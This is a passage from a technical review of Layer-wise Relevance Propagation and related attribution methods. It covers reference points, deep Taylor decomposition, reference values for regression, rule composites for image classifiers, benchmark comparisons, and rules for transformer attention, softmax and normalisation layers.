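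Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero changed in the same way as LRP. Deep SHAP hardly changed, because it takes its reference from the training data, which shifted too. The only LRP variant that passed used the flat rule in the lowest layer. The flat rule divides relevance equally among a neuron's inputs regardless of their values, so it gives only a coarse picture. A network trained on shifted images produced maps very similar to those of the adjusted network, so the effect doesn't depend on the artificial change to the biases.

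The shifted maps still explain the prediction, but relative to an image filled entirely with frame pixels, because that is what an all-zero input represents after the shift. Few users would ask for this comparison, and the software doesn't warn them that preprocessing has changed the reference. Converting an input temperature from kelvin to degrees Celsius changes the reference in the same way. Multiplying a feature by a positive constant is harmless, as with the change from kilometres to metres in the flat example.

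A user can also apply the shift deliberately. Subtracting a chosen reference input x̂ from the data and adding Σ_j w_jk x̂_j to each first-layer bias makes x̂ the new zero, without any retraining. In a ReLU network, the z-rule then gives

R_i = (x_i − x̂_i) · ∂f/∂x_i

For the flat, with the average flat as x̂, this returns −30 and −20. In a deep network, the relevances add up to f(x) − f(x̂) only if the network is linear between the two inputs. The shifted inputs are often negative, so the plain gamma rule is unsuitable for the first layer.

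### One root point per neuron

A zero input describes the z-rule's reference well, but not the references of the other rules. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) introduced deep Taylor decomposition, which describes the reference behind each rule.

It starts from the ordinary Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by a straight line or plane. If x̃ is a root point, an input where the function is zero, then

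f(x) ≈ Σ_i (x_i − x̃_i) · ∂f/∂x_i, with the derivative taken at x̃

Each term of the sum can serve as a relevance score. A good root point resembles the input but lacks whatever made the output positive, for example the same photograph of a street with the building blurred out. In a deep network, finding such a point requires a slow search that may fail, and the approximation can leave much of the output unexplained.

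Montavon and colleagues therefore expand one neuron at a time. An active ReLU neuron is a linear function of its inputs, so the expansion is exact, and its root points are easy to find. They lie wherever the contributions and the bias add up to zero. To pick one, start at the actual activations a_j and move in some direction v until the pre-activation reaches zero. The root point is then ã_j = a_j − t · v_j, with t = z_k / Σ_l w_lk v_l, and neuron j receives the share

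w_jk v_j / Σ_l w_lk v_l

Each choice of direction gives a different rule. Without a bias, v_j = a_j gives the z-rule. Setting v_j to a_j for positive weights and zero for negative weights gives alpha-1-beta-0 when the activations are non-negative. Setting v_j to (1 + γ)a_j for positive weights and a_j for negative weights gives the gamma rule.

The first hidden neuron in the two-input network has activations of 2 and 1 coming in, weights of 1 and −1, and a pre-activation of 1. If its relevance is also 1, the rules give:

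| Rule | Root point | Relevances |
|---|---|---|
| z-rule | (0, 0) | 2 and −1 |
| Gamma of 0.25 | (0.33, 0.33) | 1.67 and −0.67 |
| Gamma of 1 | (0.67, 0.67) | 1.33 and −0.33 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 | (1, 1) | 1 and 0 |

The z-rule compares the neuron's state with one in which both inputs are absent. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule keeps the opposing input at its actual value of 1 and measures how much of the supporting input is needed to overcome it. The opposing input is the same in both states, so it gets no relevance. The gamma rule's root points lie between the reference states of the other two rules.

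A positive bias can make the root point impossible. If the neuron has a bias of 1, its pre-activation is 2, and moving towards zero in proportion to the activations reaches a root only at (−2, −1), which a ReLU layer can't produce because its activations are never negative. This root corresponds to the version of the z-rule that leaves the bias out of the denominator, which gives inflated messages of 4 and −2. The usual z-rule keeps the reference at (0, 0), where the neuron's value is 1 instead of 0, and assigns that 1 to the bias. Montavon and colleagues avoided the problem by allowing only biases of zero or less.

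They also assumed that the function being explained is never negative and that no feature should get negative relevance. They describe a model that meets the second condition as "devoid of contradictory evidence". That may be reasonable when the output measures how much of an object is present, but explaining a temperature forecast requires negative relevance. Their first experiment trained a network to output 100 if an image contained a digit from 0 to 3 and 0 otherwise. This is technically regression but really a detection task, so it provides little evidence about continuous outputs in which opposing effects balance.

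### How much the theory justifies

Sixt and Landgraf's main objection in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) is that the theory allows almost anything. They argue that if the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the procedure reduces to the gradient times the difference between the input and its root point. The z-rule without biases is an example, since all its roots are at zero. If the root points move with the input, as they do for the gamma rule and alpha-1-beta-0, their movement adds a term to the relevances. Because the theory hardly restricts this movement, a suitable choice of root points can produce any explanation.

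Their other objection is that the root points are often in the wrong place. A ReLU network consists of many linear regions, and its gradient is constant within each one. A first-order expansion is exact only if the root point and the input are in the same region, and Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer doesn't enlarge the permitted area. They then computed the root points for 1,000 random inputs to a network with three layers of ten neurons. With a gamma of 1, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, which is necessary for being in the same region. Nearly 14% gave exactly the same network output as the input, so they can't explain that output. These results are enough to refute a general guarantee, but the network had random, untrained weights, and the percentages may be quite different in trained networks.

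Restricting the biases doesn't restore the guarantee. With biases of −1, for example, an all-zero input produces an output of zero, but the gradient there is also zero, so an expansion around that point explains nothing.

Sixt and Landgraf conclude that users shouldn't cite the theory as a reason to trust LRP. This seems right. The theory does define what each rule treats as a neuron's "off" state, and it can show that a rule's reference is impossible for the layer in question. It doesn't determine which off state is appropriate for a given task, and unlike the Shapley value, it has no set of conditions that only one method satisfies. It also can't combine thousands of separate root points into one reference input, so someone who uses the gamma rule in every hidden layer can't name a single alternative temperature map or flat that the explanation is measured against.

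But the critique doesn't show that the gamma rule gives bad explanations. A rule with a weak derivation may still agree well with a good standard, and whether it does has to be tested empirically. Higgs and colleagues (2026) still list a theoretical basis for choosing rules in regression as future work.

### Why 1,100 and not 1,000?

Someone explaining a regression output often has an alternative output in mind and no particular alternative input. Letzgus and colleagues write this reference value as ỹ and define the function to explain as

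g(x) = f(x) − ỹ

Their example is an auction in which two bidders offer 1,100 and 900 and the item sells for the higher bid. A small ReLU network can compute the maximum of two positive bids exactly:

f(x) = ½ ReLU(x_1 + x_2) + ½ ReLU(x_1 − x_2) + ½ ReLU(x_2 − x_1)

The hidden activations are 2,000, 200 and 0. They contribute 1,000, 100 and 0 to the output, so the predicted price is 1,100.

With a reference value of zero, the Shapley values are easy to work out. If the first bidder arrives first, that bidder raises the price by 1,100 and the second adds nothing. If the second bidder arrives first, the price rises by 900 and then by 200. The averages are 650 and 450. The result of LRP, with the z-rule in the output layer, depends on the rule in the first layer:

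| First-layer rule | First bidder | Second bidder |
|---|---|---|
| z-rule | 1,100 | 0 |
| Gamma of 2.5 | 680 | 420 |
| Infinite gamma | 650 | 450 |
| Shapley values | 650 | 450 |

The z-rule reflects the gradient, which shows that a slightly different second bid would not change the price. The gamma rule comes much closer to the Shapley values here because it limits the opposing shares of 550 and −450 that the z-rule passes back from the second hidden neuron.

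Now suppose the seller would not accept less than 1,000 and wants to know who is responsible for the extra 100. Only the first bidder offered more than 1,000, so the sensible answer is 100 for the first bidder and 0 for the second. The Shapley values are the same if any price below 1,000 counts as zero benefit.

Subtracting 1,000 from the output bias makes the network output 100, but with the z-rule in the output layer, it doesn't change the bidders' relevances. The hidden neurons still contribute 1,000 and 100 and keep those relevances, while the output bias gets −1,000. Letzgus and colleagues therefore describe the change as adding only an unexplained term.

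This behaviour is desirable when the units change. Adding 273.15 to a network's output bias changes its prediction from 15°C to 288.15 kelvin, and the relevances of its features should stay the same. If the software leaves the bias out of the denominator, however, every relevance is about 19 times as large in kelvin, although a kelvin and a degree Celsius are the same size. In the auction, leaving out the bias multiplies every relevance by 100/1,100. With a gamma of 2.5 in the first layer, the bidders then get 62 and 38, so the second bidder still gets more than a third of the benefit despite contributing nothing to it.

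Another option is to train a classifier to predict whether the price exceeds 1,000. Letzgus and colleagues reject this because many different functions cross zero at the same place. A classifier only needs to get the boundary right, so its score may have little to do with how many euros the price is above 1,000.

### Retraining and restructuring

Letzgus and colleagues propose two ways to build the reference value into the network. The first is to retrain a copy of the network to predict g(x), using mainly examples whose outputs are near the reference value. The output bias has to stay frozen, because otherwise training may adjust only the bias. They also suggest keeping the lower layers fixed and training until the copy is as accurate as the original.

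Retraining requires the training data and a lot of computation for each reference value. It also produces a different model, which may pick up a misleading cue that the original never used or lose one that the original relied on. If it loses one, the explanation won't show this fault in the model that people use.

The second way, restructuring, leaves the function intact and rewrites the last two layers, which must be a ReLU layer followed by a linear one. The first step, called flooding, chooses reference activations for the ReLU layer. It lowers all activations by the same amount t, stopping at zero, until the output equals the reference value:

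ã_j = max(a_j − t, 0), with Σ_j ã_j w_j = ỹ

In the auction, t is 100 and the reference activations are 1,900, 100 and 0, which would give a price of 1,000. Subtracting them from the actual activations leaves 100, 100 and 0, so flooding caps every activation at t. The neurons for the sum of the bids and for their difference now contribute 50 each instead of 1,000 and 100, so the general price level no longer outweighs the difference between the bidders.

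The remaining activations are ReLU outputs with a constant subtracted, which the usual LRP rules can't handle. The second step replaces each one with three ordinary ReLU neurons:

ReLU(z) − ã = ReLU(z − ã) + ReLU(−z) − ReLU(−z + ã)

For the sum neuron, this is ReLU(100) + ReLU(−2,000) − ReLU(−100) = 100. The new network has three times as many neurons in its last hidden layer and outputs exactly f(x) − ỹ for every input.

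Whether this changes the explanation depends on the rule. The table gives the results for the auction, again with the z-rule in the output layer:

| First-layer rule | Bias in the denominator | First bidder | Second bidder | Biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-rule | Kept | 1,100 | 0 | −1,000 |
| z-rule | Left out | 302.5 | −202.5 | 0 |
| Gamma of 2.5 | Kept | 105 | 15 | −20 |
| Gamma of 2.5 | Left out | 93 | 7 | 0 |
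| Infinite gamma | Either | 77.5 | 22.5 | 0 |

With the z-rule and the biases included, restructuring the network does not change the relevances. The new network differs from the old one only by a constant, so it has the same gradient, and the z-rule is Gradient × Input. A tiny epsilon makes no practical difference. Leaving out the biases changes the relevances but inflates them, as described in the section on the z-rule. A gamma of 2.5 comes close to the ideal answer of 100 and 0, with or without the biases. An infinite gamma does worse, although it matched the Shapley values exactly when the reference value was zero. The best gamma for a network can therefore depend on the reference value.

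The output layer should keep the z-rule. A nearby reference value makes the network's output small by design, and the earlier sections showed how epsilon and gamma distort small outputs. Gamma would also disturb the pairs of new neurons whose contributions are supposed to cancel. For example, two of the three copies of the third hidden neuron each have an activation of 200 and contribute 100 and −100.

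### The test on five datasets

Letzgus and colleagues compared both methods with Shapley values on five regression tasks with 4 to 13 features. The three synthetic tasks were to predict the maximum of eight numbers, a linear function and a standard nonlinear function. The other two used real data on diabetes progression and Boston house prices. Each network had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons, and gamma was 2.5 in the first layer and 0 in the second. They set the reference values a quarter, half and three quarters of the way from the prediction for an all-zero input to the highest prediction.

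For comparison, they also adjusted ordinary LRP explanations by scaling or shifting them. Scaling multiplies every relevance by (y − ỹ) / y, where y is the prediction. Shifting subtracts an equal part of ỹ from each feature's relevance. The error was the mean squared difference from the Shapley values, divided by the error of random attributions with the correct sum, so a method that does no better than chance scores 1.

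Averaged over all tasks, restructuring's error was more than 22% lower than scaling's, and retraining's was 17% lower. Restructuring improved on scaling by about 15% for the maximum and by 34% for the nonlinear function. Both methods beat scaling in all 15 combinations of task and reference value, though sometimes by less than the variation between repeated runs. Retraining beat restructuring in six of the 15. Shifting was usually worse than chance, with errors as high as 47, because it divides the reference value equally among all features, including those that have no effect.

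The improvement is consistent, but restructuring scored between 0.12 and 0.61, so even its best result was some distance from the Shapley values. One possible reason is that Letzgus and colleagues standardised the inputs and then used the weight-based gamma rule in the first layer, where negative features can make the rule favour opposing contributions. Another is that flooding relies on large effects producing large activations. In a wide network, a large effect can be spread over many neurons with small activations, which flooding treats as fine detail. The advantage over scaling was larger in networks with only 20 hidden neurons.

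Every method in the test used the same gamma setting, so the results don't show that gamma is better than epsilon. They are evidence for building the reference value into the network. The comparison covered only predictions above the reference value, because the clipped Shapley values require it.

### Ages of faces and energies of molecules

Two larger examples suggest what a reference value can add. In the first, Letzgus and colleagues trained an image network on about 20,000 photographs to predict a person's age, and restructured it for reference values of 10, 40 and 80 years. For a 96-year-old, the comparison with 10 gave positive relevance to the whole face, while the comparison with 80 highlighted mainly the area around the eyes. For a 50-year-old compared with 40, no part of the face stood out.

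In a photograph of a baby, the baby's hat gained relevance as the reference value rose, perhaps because the network treated it as white hair. A map against a single fixed reference could easily have failed to show this possible fault.

These results are based on three faces judged by eye. For predictions below the reference value, Letzgus and colleagues also had to change the flooding formula to treat positive and negative output weights differently. The convolutional layers used alpha-1-beta-0, and the dense layers used the epsilon rule with the biases ignored. As in the auction, ignoring the biases lets the reference value affect such a rule but can also inflate the relevances.

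In the molecule example, a graph neural network called SchNet predicted the energy needed to separate a molecule into individual atoms, and an extension of LRP assigned that energy to atoms and bonds. With a reference value of zero, the atoms received so much relevance that the bonds were hard to tell apart. Letzgus and colleagues then retrained the network relative to the average energy per atom in molecules with only single bonds. Double bonds and aromatic rings now stood out, as a chemist would expect. But averaged across 100 molecules, both versions of the network gave stronger bonds more relevance, so the original had learned the same pattern and changing the reference value mainly made it easier to see.

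They also stretched one carbon–oxygen bond by 0.4 ångströms (0.04 nanometres). The retrained network's explanation changed clearly around that bond, while the original's hardly changed. But the original network predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts and the retrained one 2.46, although their average errors on ordinary molecules were almost the same, at 0.017 and 0.015. Some of the difference between the explanations may therefore come from the model and not from the reference value. A user who retrains should compare the two networks' predictions on the inputs to be explained, since similar average accuracy doesn't guarantee that they agree there.

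## Choosing rules for a classifier

People who explain an image classifier with LRP rarely use the same rule in every layer. They use a composite, which assigns different rules to different layers of one network. The standard composite for convolutional classifiers has the z-rule near the output, the epsilon rule in the middle and the gamma rule near the input. It comes from the 2019 chapter by Montavon and colleagues, and Montavon's *LRP tutorial* (2016), updated in the same year as the chapter, contains the code. For VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional and 3 dense layers, the code uses these settings:

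| Part of the network | Rule | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Three dense layers, next to the output | z-rule | None |
| Upper six convolutional layers | Epsilon rule | 0.25 times the layer's typical pre-activation |
| Next six convolutional layers | Gamma rule | Gamma of 0.25 |
| First convolutional layer, next to the pixels | Pixel rule | Lowest and highest possible pixel values |

The gamma rule belongs in the lower layers, near the input. The code applies it up to layer 16, counting from the input, and the tutorial says that its rules follow the chapter's section on choosing them. Some recent summaries mistakenly put the gamma rule in the upper layers, perhaps because the backward pass reaches the lower layers last.

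The tutorial also treats max-pooling layers as average-pooling layers during the backward pass. Relevance then spreads over all the pooled neurons instead of going only to the one with the largest value.

The first layer needs its own rule because pixel values can be negative after standardisation. Let l_i and h_i be the lowest and highest values that pixel i can have. The pixel rule is

R_i = Σ_j [ (a_i w_ij − l_i w_ij⁺ − h_i w_ij⁻) / Σ_m (a_m w_mj − l_m w_mj⁺ − h_m w_mj⁻) ] · R_j

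where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and w⁻ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. A pixel with a positive weight is compared with its lowest possible value, and a pixel with a negative weight with its highest.

Suppose pixels range from −1 to 1, and a neuron has a bias of 1 and two input pixels, with values 0 and 0.5 and weights 2 and −1. Its pre-activation is 0.5. The z-rule assigns 0% of the neuron's relevance to the first pixel, −100% to the second and 200% to the bias. The pixel rule's terms are 2 · (0 + 1) = 2 and −1 · (0.5 − 1) = 0.5, so the pixels get 80% and 20%. These terms are never negative, so no message can change sign or exceed the neuron's relevance.

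### Why each rule has its place

*EVO-LRP* (Zhang, Santacruz et al., 2025) restates the chapter's reasons for its choice of rules in the upper and middle layers. The upper layers of VGG-16 represent concepts that overlap between classes, so the explanation there has to follow the network's function closely, which the z-rule does. The middle layers stack many filters, and epsilon removes minor variation so that the most salient relevance remains.

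The cat and dog logits from the previous section show what can go wrong near the output. Fur contributed 4 to both logits, while ear shape contributed 1 to the cat logit and −1 to the dog logit. When explaining the dog logit of 3, the rules give:

| Rule in the output layer | Fur | Ear shape |
|---|---|---|
| z-rule | 4 | −1 |
| Gamma of 0.25 | 3.75 | −0.75 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 | 3 | 0 |

Alpha-1-beta-0 removes the only feature that distinguishes the two animals. A gamma of 0.25 does much less damage, but it also has little benefit in this position because there are few layers above where gradient noise could build up.

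The gamma rule suits layers near the input. Relevance has already passed through most of the network by the time it reaches them, so noise is at its worst, and few users care whether an individual pixel helped or hindered the prediction. The gamma rule limits the large opposing messages that create this noise. It is also safe in these layers because the activations from the ReLU layers below are never negative.

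Favouring positive contributions in the lower layers doesn't make the whole map positive. The proof that alpha-1-beta-0 preserves the sign of the output also applies to each neuron separately: whatever sign a neuron's relevance has, its inputs receive the same sign. If the z-rule has already given some neurons positive and others negative relevance, both signs reach the input. In the two-input network without biases, keeping the z-rule at the output neuron and changing only the hidden layer gives:

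| Rule in the hidden layer | Relevance of x_1 | Relevance of x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| z-rule | 5 | −4 |
| Gamma of 0.25 | 4 | −3 |
| Gamma of 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 | 2 | −1 |

With alpha-1-beta-0 in both layers, the relevances were 1 for x_1 and 0 for x_2, so x_2 seemed to have no effect. The composite gives x_2 a relevance of −1, all from the second hidden neuron. The first hidden neuron has contributions of 2 and −1 and a relevance of 3, so the z-rule would pass 6 to x_1 and −3 to x_2, whereas alpha-1-beta-0 passes 3 and 0. A composite with alpha-1-beta-0 in its lower layers can therefore show evidence against a class but may understate it.

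### How much relevance falls on the object

Composites spread because their heatmaps looked better. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) was the first paper to measure whether composites are better. Its composite used the z-rule, or the epsilon rule with a tiny epsilon, in the dense layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. Some versions added the flat rule in the first layer, dividing relevance equally among each neuron's inputs, but none used the gamma rule.

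They tested two networks on photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. They ran CaffeNet on about 10,000 images from PASCAL VOC 2007, many of which show objects of several classes, and VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, each labelled with one class. To check that the networks relied mainly on the objects, they covered either the object or the background with a uniform colour. Covering the object lowered the logit of the correct class more than covering the background did.

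Their main measure is the share of all positive relevance that falls inside the box. A second measure multiplies this share by the ratio of image area to box area, which gives more weight to small objects. A map that spreads relevance evenly scores 1 on this second measure.

| Rules | VOC, share | VOC, weighted | ImageNet, share | ImageNet, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite with α = 2 and flat first layer | 0.532 | 2.716 | 0.714 | 1.902 |
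| Composite with α = 1 | 0.539 | 2.664 | 0.690 | 1.704 |
| z-rule in every layer | 0.480 | 2.128 | 0.632 | 1.347 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 in every layer | 0.403 | 1.486 | 0.699 | 1.609 |
| Even spread | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 | 1.000 |

Of the two uniform rules, alpha-1-beta-0 does better on ImageNet and the z-rule does better on VOC. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute the z-rule's poor result on ImageNet to network depth, since by their count VGG-16 has 21 layers and CaffeNet has 13. Alpha-1-beta-0 does badly on VOC because it tends to highlight every object in the picture, whichever class the user asks about. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the uniform rules gave much the same map for both animals, while the composite rules gave different ones. This fits the finding in *When Explanations Lie*, by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, that many such maps don't depend on the parameters of the later layers,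 where the network separates the classes.

The composites beat both uniform rules on the weighted measure in both datasets, and using a composite mattered more than the choice of α or whether the first layer used the flat rule. The results for the plain share are less clear. On ImageNet, the composite with α = 1 scored 0.690, slightly below the 0.699 for alpha-1-beta-0 in every layer, so its advantage there is limited to smaller objects. Using the flat rule in the first layer raised the weighted score on VOC from 2.475 to 2.716 with α = 2 but lowered it from 2.664 to 2.598 with α = 1.

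Both measures ignore negative relevance, so a map is not penalised for omitting the evidence against a class. This favours the alpha-1-beta-0 rule. The measures also penalise a map for assigning relevance to the background, even if the network used it. They are therefore better for detecting scattered noise than for checking whether the relevances have the right signs or sizes.

### Circles and squares with a known answer

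Mamalakis and colleagues avoided these problems with a task whose correct attributions are known in advance. Each 65 by 65 pixel image contains circular and square frames of random number, size and position. The network classifies each image by which shape covers more pixels. Relative to a blank image, every pixel of a square frame is evidence for the class "squares", and every pixel of a circular frame is evidence against it.

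The convolutional network had three convolutional layers, each followed by max-pooling, and three dense layers. After training on 450,000 images, it classified another 50,000 with slightly above 99% accuracy. This accuracy matters because if the network had learned the task badly, a correct explanation of it could differ from the intended answer.

Their composite used the z-rule in the dense layers and alpha-1-beta-0 in the convolutional layers. On the examples they show, the correlations with the true attributions were roughly:

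| Method | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|
| Composite | 0.8–0.9 |
| Composite with flat lowest layer | 0.7 |
| z-rule, Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP | 0.5–0.6 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.4 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 | 0.1–0.2 |

PatternAttribution is a related method designed to separate the informative part of an input from the distracting part. Mamalakis and colleagues report that, over many images, the composite also had the strongest correlations and alpha-1-beta-0 the weakest, but they don't show the distributions.

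The wrong signs are enough to explain the result for alpha-1-beta-0, because a method can find exactly the right pixels and still score between 0.1 and 0.2 if it gives both shapes positive relevance. One of the images has 270 pixels in square frames and 180 in a circular frame. A map that gave all these pixels equal positive relevance and left the background at zero would have a correlation of only 0.19 with the truth. For another image, with 342 circle pixels and 255 square pixels, the correlation would be 0.14.

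The z-rule mostly gives relevance scores the correct sign, but gradient noise makes the scores less accurate. The gradient varies fairly smoothly in shallow networks, but this smoothness disappears as depth increases.

If a map consisted of the true attributions plus unrelated noise, a correlation of 0.55 would mean that the noise had 2.3 times the variance of the true attributions, and a correlation of 0.85 would mean that it had only 0.4 times. By this rough estimate, the composite removes more than four fifths of the noise variance. This works because the z-rule handles only the three dense layers, where it separates evidence for squares from evidence for circles. Alpha-1-beta-0 then propagates each kind of evidence down to the pixels without letting opposing messages grow.

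The benchmark favors the composite in some ways. The true attribution is the same for every pixel of a frame, which gives smooth maps an advantage, although the network may rely more on corners or curves. The background pixels are zero, so the LRP rules that ignore zero inputs automatically get them right. These rules lost that advantage in the shift test.

Mamalakis and colleagues also explained a network, almost twice as deep, that counts atmospheric rivers (long bands of water vapour) in simulated weather maps. The explanations from the z-rule and the other gradient-based methods were too noisy to support a firm conclusion about how the network worked. This task has no known correct explanation to compare them with, and the network classified only 62% of the test images correctly, so the experiment illustrates the effect of depth but can't be used to rank the rules.

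Both studies support using different rules in different layers. Neither tested gamma near the input, so neither shows that it is better there than alpha-1-beta-0. The argument for using gamma there is that it keeps some of the opposing evidence that alpha-1-beta-0 discards, as in the two-input network.

### Four rules on small graphs

Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) compared four rules, including gamma, in a biology paper, *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*. They tested the rules on graph neural networks, which classify sets of connected nodes. Each graph had 8 to 12 nodes, with one value each. In each of the network's three layers, every node combined its own value with the sum of its neighbours' values.

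They built four kinds of graph in which they knew the nodes that determined the class. The signal was in a central node and its neighbours (a hub), in five connected nodes (a pathway), in five nodes with a signal that grew from one to the next (a cascade), or in a single node. The table gives the share of absolute relevance on these nodes:

| Signal | Epsilon | Gamma | Alpha-beta | Alpha-1-beta-0 (z-plus) |
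|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.967 | 0.975 | 0.845 | 0.592 |
| Pathway | 0.890 | 0.913 | 0.683 | 0.570 |
| Cascade | 0.873 | 0.883 | 0.594 | 0.556 |
| Single node | 0.164 | 0.223 | 0.213 | 0.229 |

For the hub, pathway and cascade, the epsilon and gamma rules gave the highest relevance to one of the correct nodes in every graph. The other two rules did so in only 60% to 64% of graphs. No rule worked well for the single node, but the network classified only 80% of those graphs correctly.

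Gamma scored higher than epsilon in all four rows, by 0.01 to 0.06, but this is weak evidence that it is the better rule. When Higgins and colleagues compared epsilon with other explanation methods in another experiment, it scored 0.718 on the pathway and 0.774 on the cascade, well below the 0.890 and 0.873 in the table. These differences between experiments are larger than the gap between the two rules. The network also had only three layers, so there was little gradient noise for gamma to remove.

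The poor result for z-plus also has a specific cause. In about half the graphs, the signal consisted of strongly negative values. This version of the rule sets negative inputs to zero before sharing relevance, so it could give the correct nodes no relevance in those graphs. That alone could keep its hit rate near one half. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule as defined in this report would keep a negative input when its weight is also negative, because their product is positive.

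### Searching for the best settings

One can search automatically for good settings instead of reasoning about where to place each rule. Zhang and colleagues did this for VGG-16 on ImageNet with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly generates candidate settings and concentrates on the region around the best ones. They used one rule throughout the network but allowed epsilon, or alpha and beta, to differ between layers. A single search could try up to 30,000 settings, in 300 generations of 100 candidates. They tuned the settings on 64 images.

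The search optimised three measures. Faithfulness compares the relevance of pixels with the change in the logits when those pixels are hidden. Sparseness is higher when a few pixels hold most of the relevance. Sensitivity is the change in the map after a small random change to the image, so a lower value is better.

| Rule | Faithfulness | Sparseness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-rule | 0.086 | 0.492 | 1.16 |
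| Epsilon rule, tuned | 0.058 | 0.723 | 0.85 |
| Alpha-beta rule, tuned | 1.46 | 0.670 | 0.27 |

The tuned alpha-beta rule looks far better than the others on faithfulness and sensitivity. Searches that optimised two measures at once reached almost the same values, so the measures don't seem to conflict much for this rule. We would expect low sensitivity from a rule that resists gradient noise.

The faithfulness scores are harder to trust. Zhang and colleagues define faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which can't exceed 1, yet the tuned alpha-beta rule scores 1.46, so the reported score must be something else. The tuned epsilon-rule also scores lower than the z-rule, which scores 0.086. The search allowed any epsilon above 0 and up to 1, and a tiny epsilon reproduces the z-rule, so a successful search for faithfulness should have scored at least as high. Either the search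 missed this solution or the two rows aren't fully comparable.

Zhang and colleagues also searched over composites, which can use different types of rule in different layers. These did not consistently beat a single rule with a different setting for each layer. They attribute this to the size of the search space and the resources needed to explore it, so the result is only weak evidence against composites. They did not implement the gamma rule.

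A tuned map also depends on the measure used for tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that optimising the alpha-beta rule for sparseness produced maps that highlighted the outlines of objects, while optimising it for faithfulness produced maps that covered broader regions for the same network. A sharp outline in a tuned map therefore does not prove that the network relies on outlines.

### What changes in transformers

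The standard composite is designed for a stack of convolutional and dense layers with ReLU. Transformers, the networks used in language models and many image classifiers, contain operations that don't fit this pattern. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) derive separate rules for these operations in *AttnLRP*.

The network computes both the values that an attention layer averages and the attention weights from the input, so the layer multiplies one activation by another. The z-rule was designed for activations multiplied by fixed weights. Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 to give 2. Gradient × Input assigns 2 to each factor, a total of 4, which is the same double counting as in the x · y example from the introduction. AttnLRP halves the shares. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, give the relevance of the attention weight A_ji as

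R(A_ji) = Σ_p A_ji V_ip · R_jp / (2 O_jp + ε)

Here V_ip is component p of token i's value, O_jp is the same component of the output for token j, and R_jp is that output's relevance. A matching formula gives the values the other half. In the example, each factor receives 1, which is also its Shapley value if an absent factor counts as zero.

The attention weights come from applying softmax to a list of scores. If all N scores are zero, each output is 1/N, so part of every output doesn't come from the scores. Achtibat and colleagues compare this part to a bias and let it absorb relevance. Their rule is

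R_i = x_i · (R′_i − s_i Σ_j R′_j)

where x_i is a score, s_i is the corresponding softmax output and R′_i is the relevance of that output. It follows from the derivative of the softmax: the derivative of s_j with respect to x_i is s_j (1 − s_i) if i and j are the same and −s_j s_i otherwise. Multiplying by x_i · R′_j / s_j and adding up over j gives the rule.

For scores of 2 and 0, the softmax outputs are about 0.88 and 0.12. If the first output has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first score receives 2 · (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second receives 0. The other 0.76 goes to the implicit bias. Several earlier methods assigned all the relevance to the scores, and Achtibat and colleagues report that most of these variants can become severely unstable. The sigmoid causes the same difficulty under the z-rule.

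Normalisation layers divide each activation by a measure of the typical size of the activations in the same token. Doubling every activation therefore leaves the output unchanged, which is a problem for any method based on the gradient. For example, activations of 3 and 4 have a root mean square of 3.54, so the first output is 3/3.54 = 0.85. Gradient × Input assigns 0.54 to the first activation and −0.54 to the second, which sum to zero instead of 0.85. The second activation gets negative relevance only because it increases the divisor.

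Achtibat and colleagues credit an earlier method with a considerable improvement. It stops relevance from flowing through the softmax and the normalisation. If the divisor is treated as a constant, the layer only rescales each activation, so the first activation receives the full 0.85 and the second receives 0. This restores conservation, but the explanation can't show how one activation affects another through the divisor.

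Activation functions are simpler to handle. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) and AttnLRP both pass relevance through them unchanged. Early versions of LRP for transformers left out a large part of the network because they didn't propagate relevance through the blocks that contain these functions. Many transformers use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. The ratio of its output to its input always lies between 0 and 1, so it doesn't cause the extreme relevances that sigmoid and softplus do.

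Additions also need a rule, because transformers add the output of each block to its input. Lee and Millan Arias suggest sharing relevance in proportion to the absolute sizes of the two terms. If the terms are 5 and −3 and the relevance equals their sum of 2, the z-rule would give them 5 and −3. The suggested rule gives them 1.25 and 0.75, so the term that lowered the total seems to have raised it. The first flat's price in the introduction has the same fault, and checking conservation again doesn't reveal it.

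### Linear layers in language and vision models

Most of a transformer's parameters are in ordinary linear layers, where the choice between epsilon and gamma remains. Achtibat and colleagues use the epsilon rule by default and switch to gamma only in vision transformers, which split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. They observed pronounced gradient noise in vision transformers but no visible noise in language models. Later work has largely kept this division, although the settings make the names of the rules misleading:

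| Source | Language or time-series models | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Achtibat and colleagues | Epsilon | Gamma |
| Lee and Millan Arias | Gamma of 0.001 | Gamma of 0.001, and 130 in the convolutional layer |

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) also applies the epsilon rule to a transformer that forecasts time series. The paper computes relevance as the input times a modified gradient, which needs only one backward pass.

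The difference between text and images may come from how many relevance values are summed into each score. A language model represents each token by hundreds or thousands of numbers, and users add up the relevance of all of them to get one score per token. Random errors partly cancel in such a sum. In a per-pixel heatmap, each score is the sum over only three colour channels, so much more of the noise stays visible.

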